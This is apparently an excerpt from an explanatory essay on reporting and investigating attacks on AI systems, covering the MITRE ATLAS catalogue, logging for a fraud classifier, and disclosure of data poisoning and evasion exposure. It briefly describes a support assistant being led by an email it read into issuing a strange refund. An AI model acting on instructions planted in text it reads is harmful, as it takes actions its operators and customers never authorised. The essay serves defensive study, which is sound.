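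MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and companies can compare their own cases with those in it. Apruzzese and colleagues cited it in 2022 as one of the few sources on real security failures. A catalogue gives people common names for techniques, but the number of cases in it doesn't show how many companies contribute, and some cases may be researchers' demonstrations. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues pointed to researchers' calls for better ways to report AI vulnerabilities and incidents, so reporting was evidently still incomplete.

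A company can report only what its records show. For the fraud classifier, useful records would include each transaction's input values, score and model version, and whether the cardholder later disputed it. Investigators could then look for groups of missed frauds with similar input values. The search should include transactions that the classifier confidently approved, the kind of case that the study of phishing pages left out. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for forensic methods that could show whether an attacker had used gradients.

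The support assistant's logs would have to link each action to the text the assistant had read beforehand, so that an investigator could trace a strange refund to the email that caused it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* recommends telling users about every action an assistant takes, and sometimes showing a countdown with a cancel button before the action happens. Users might then notice an attack that nobody was looking for in the logs. Detailed logs contain customers' data, so the company would have to restrict who can read them and delete them after a time.

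Companies could also publish what access outsiders have to their AI systems without revealing how their models work. They could start by answering the questions that Grosse and colleagues asked: who can change the training data, how much of it comes from public sources, who can send inputs, how many they can send and what they see in return. For an assistant, companies could also state whose text it reads. Grosse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act names poisoning and evasion but requires measures against them only "where appropriate", and a company would need these answers to decide which measures are appropriate for its own systems.
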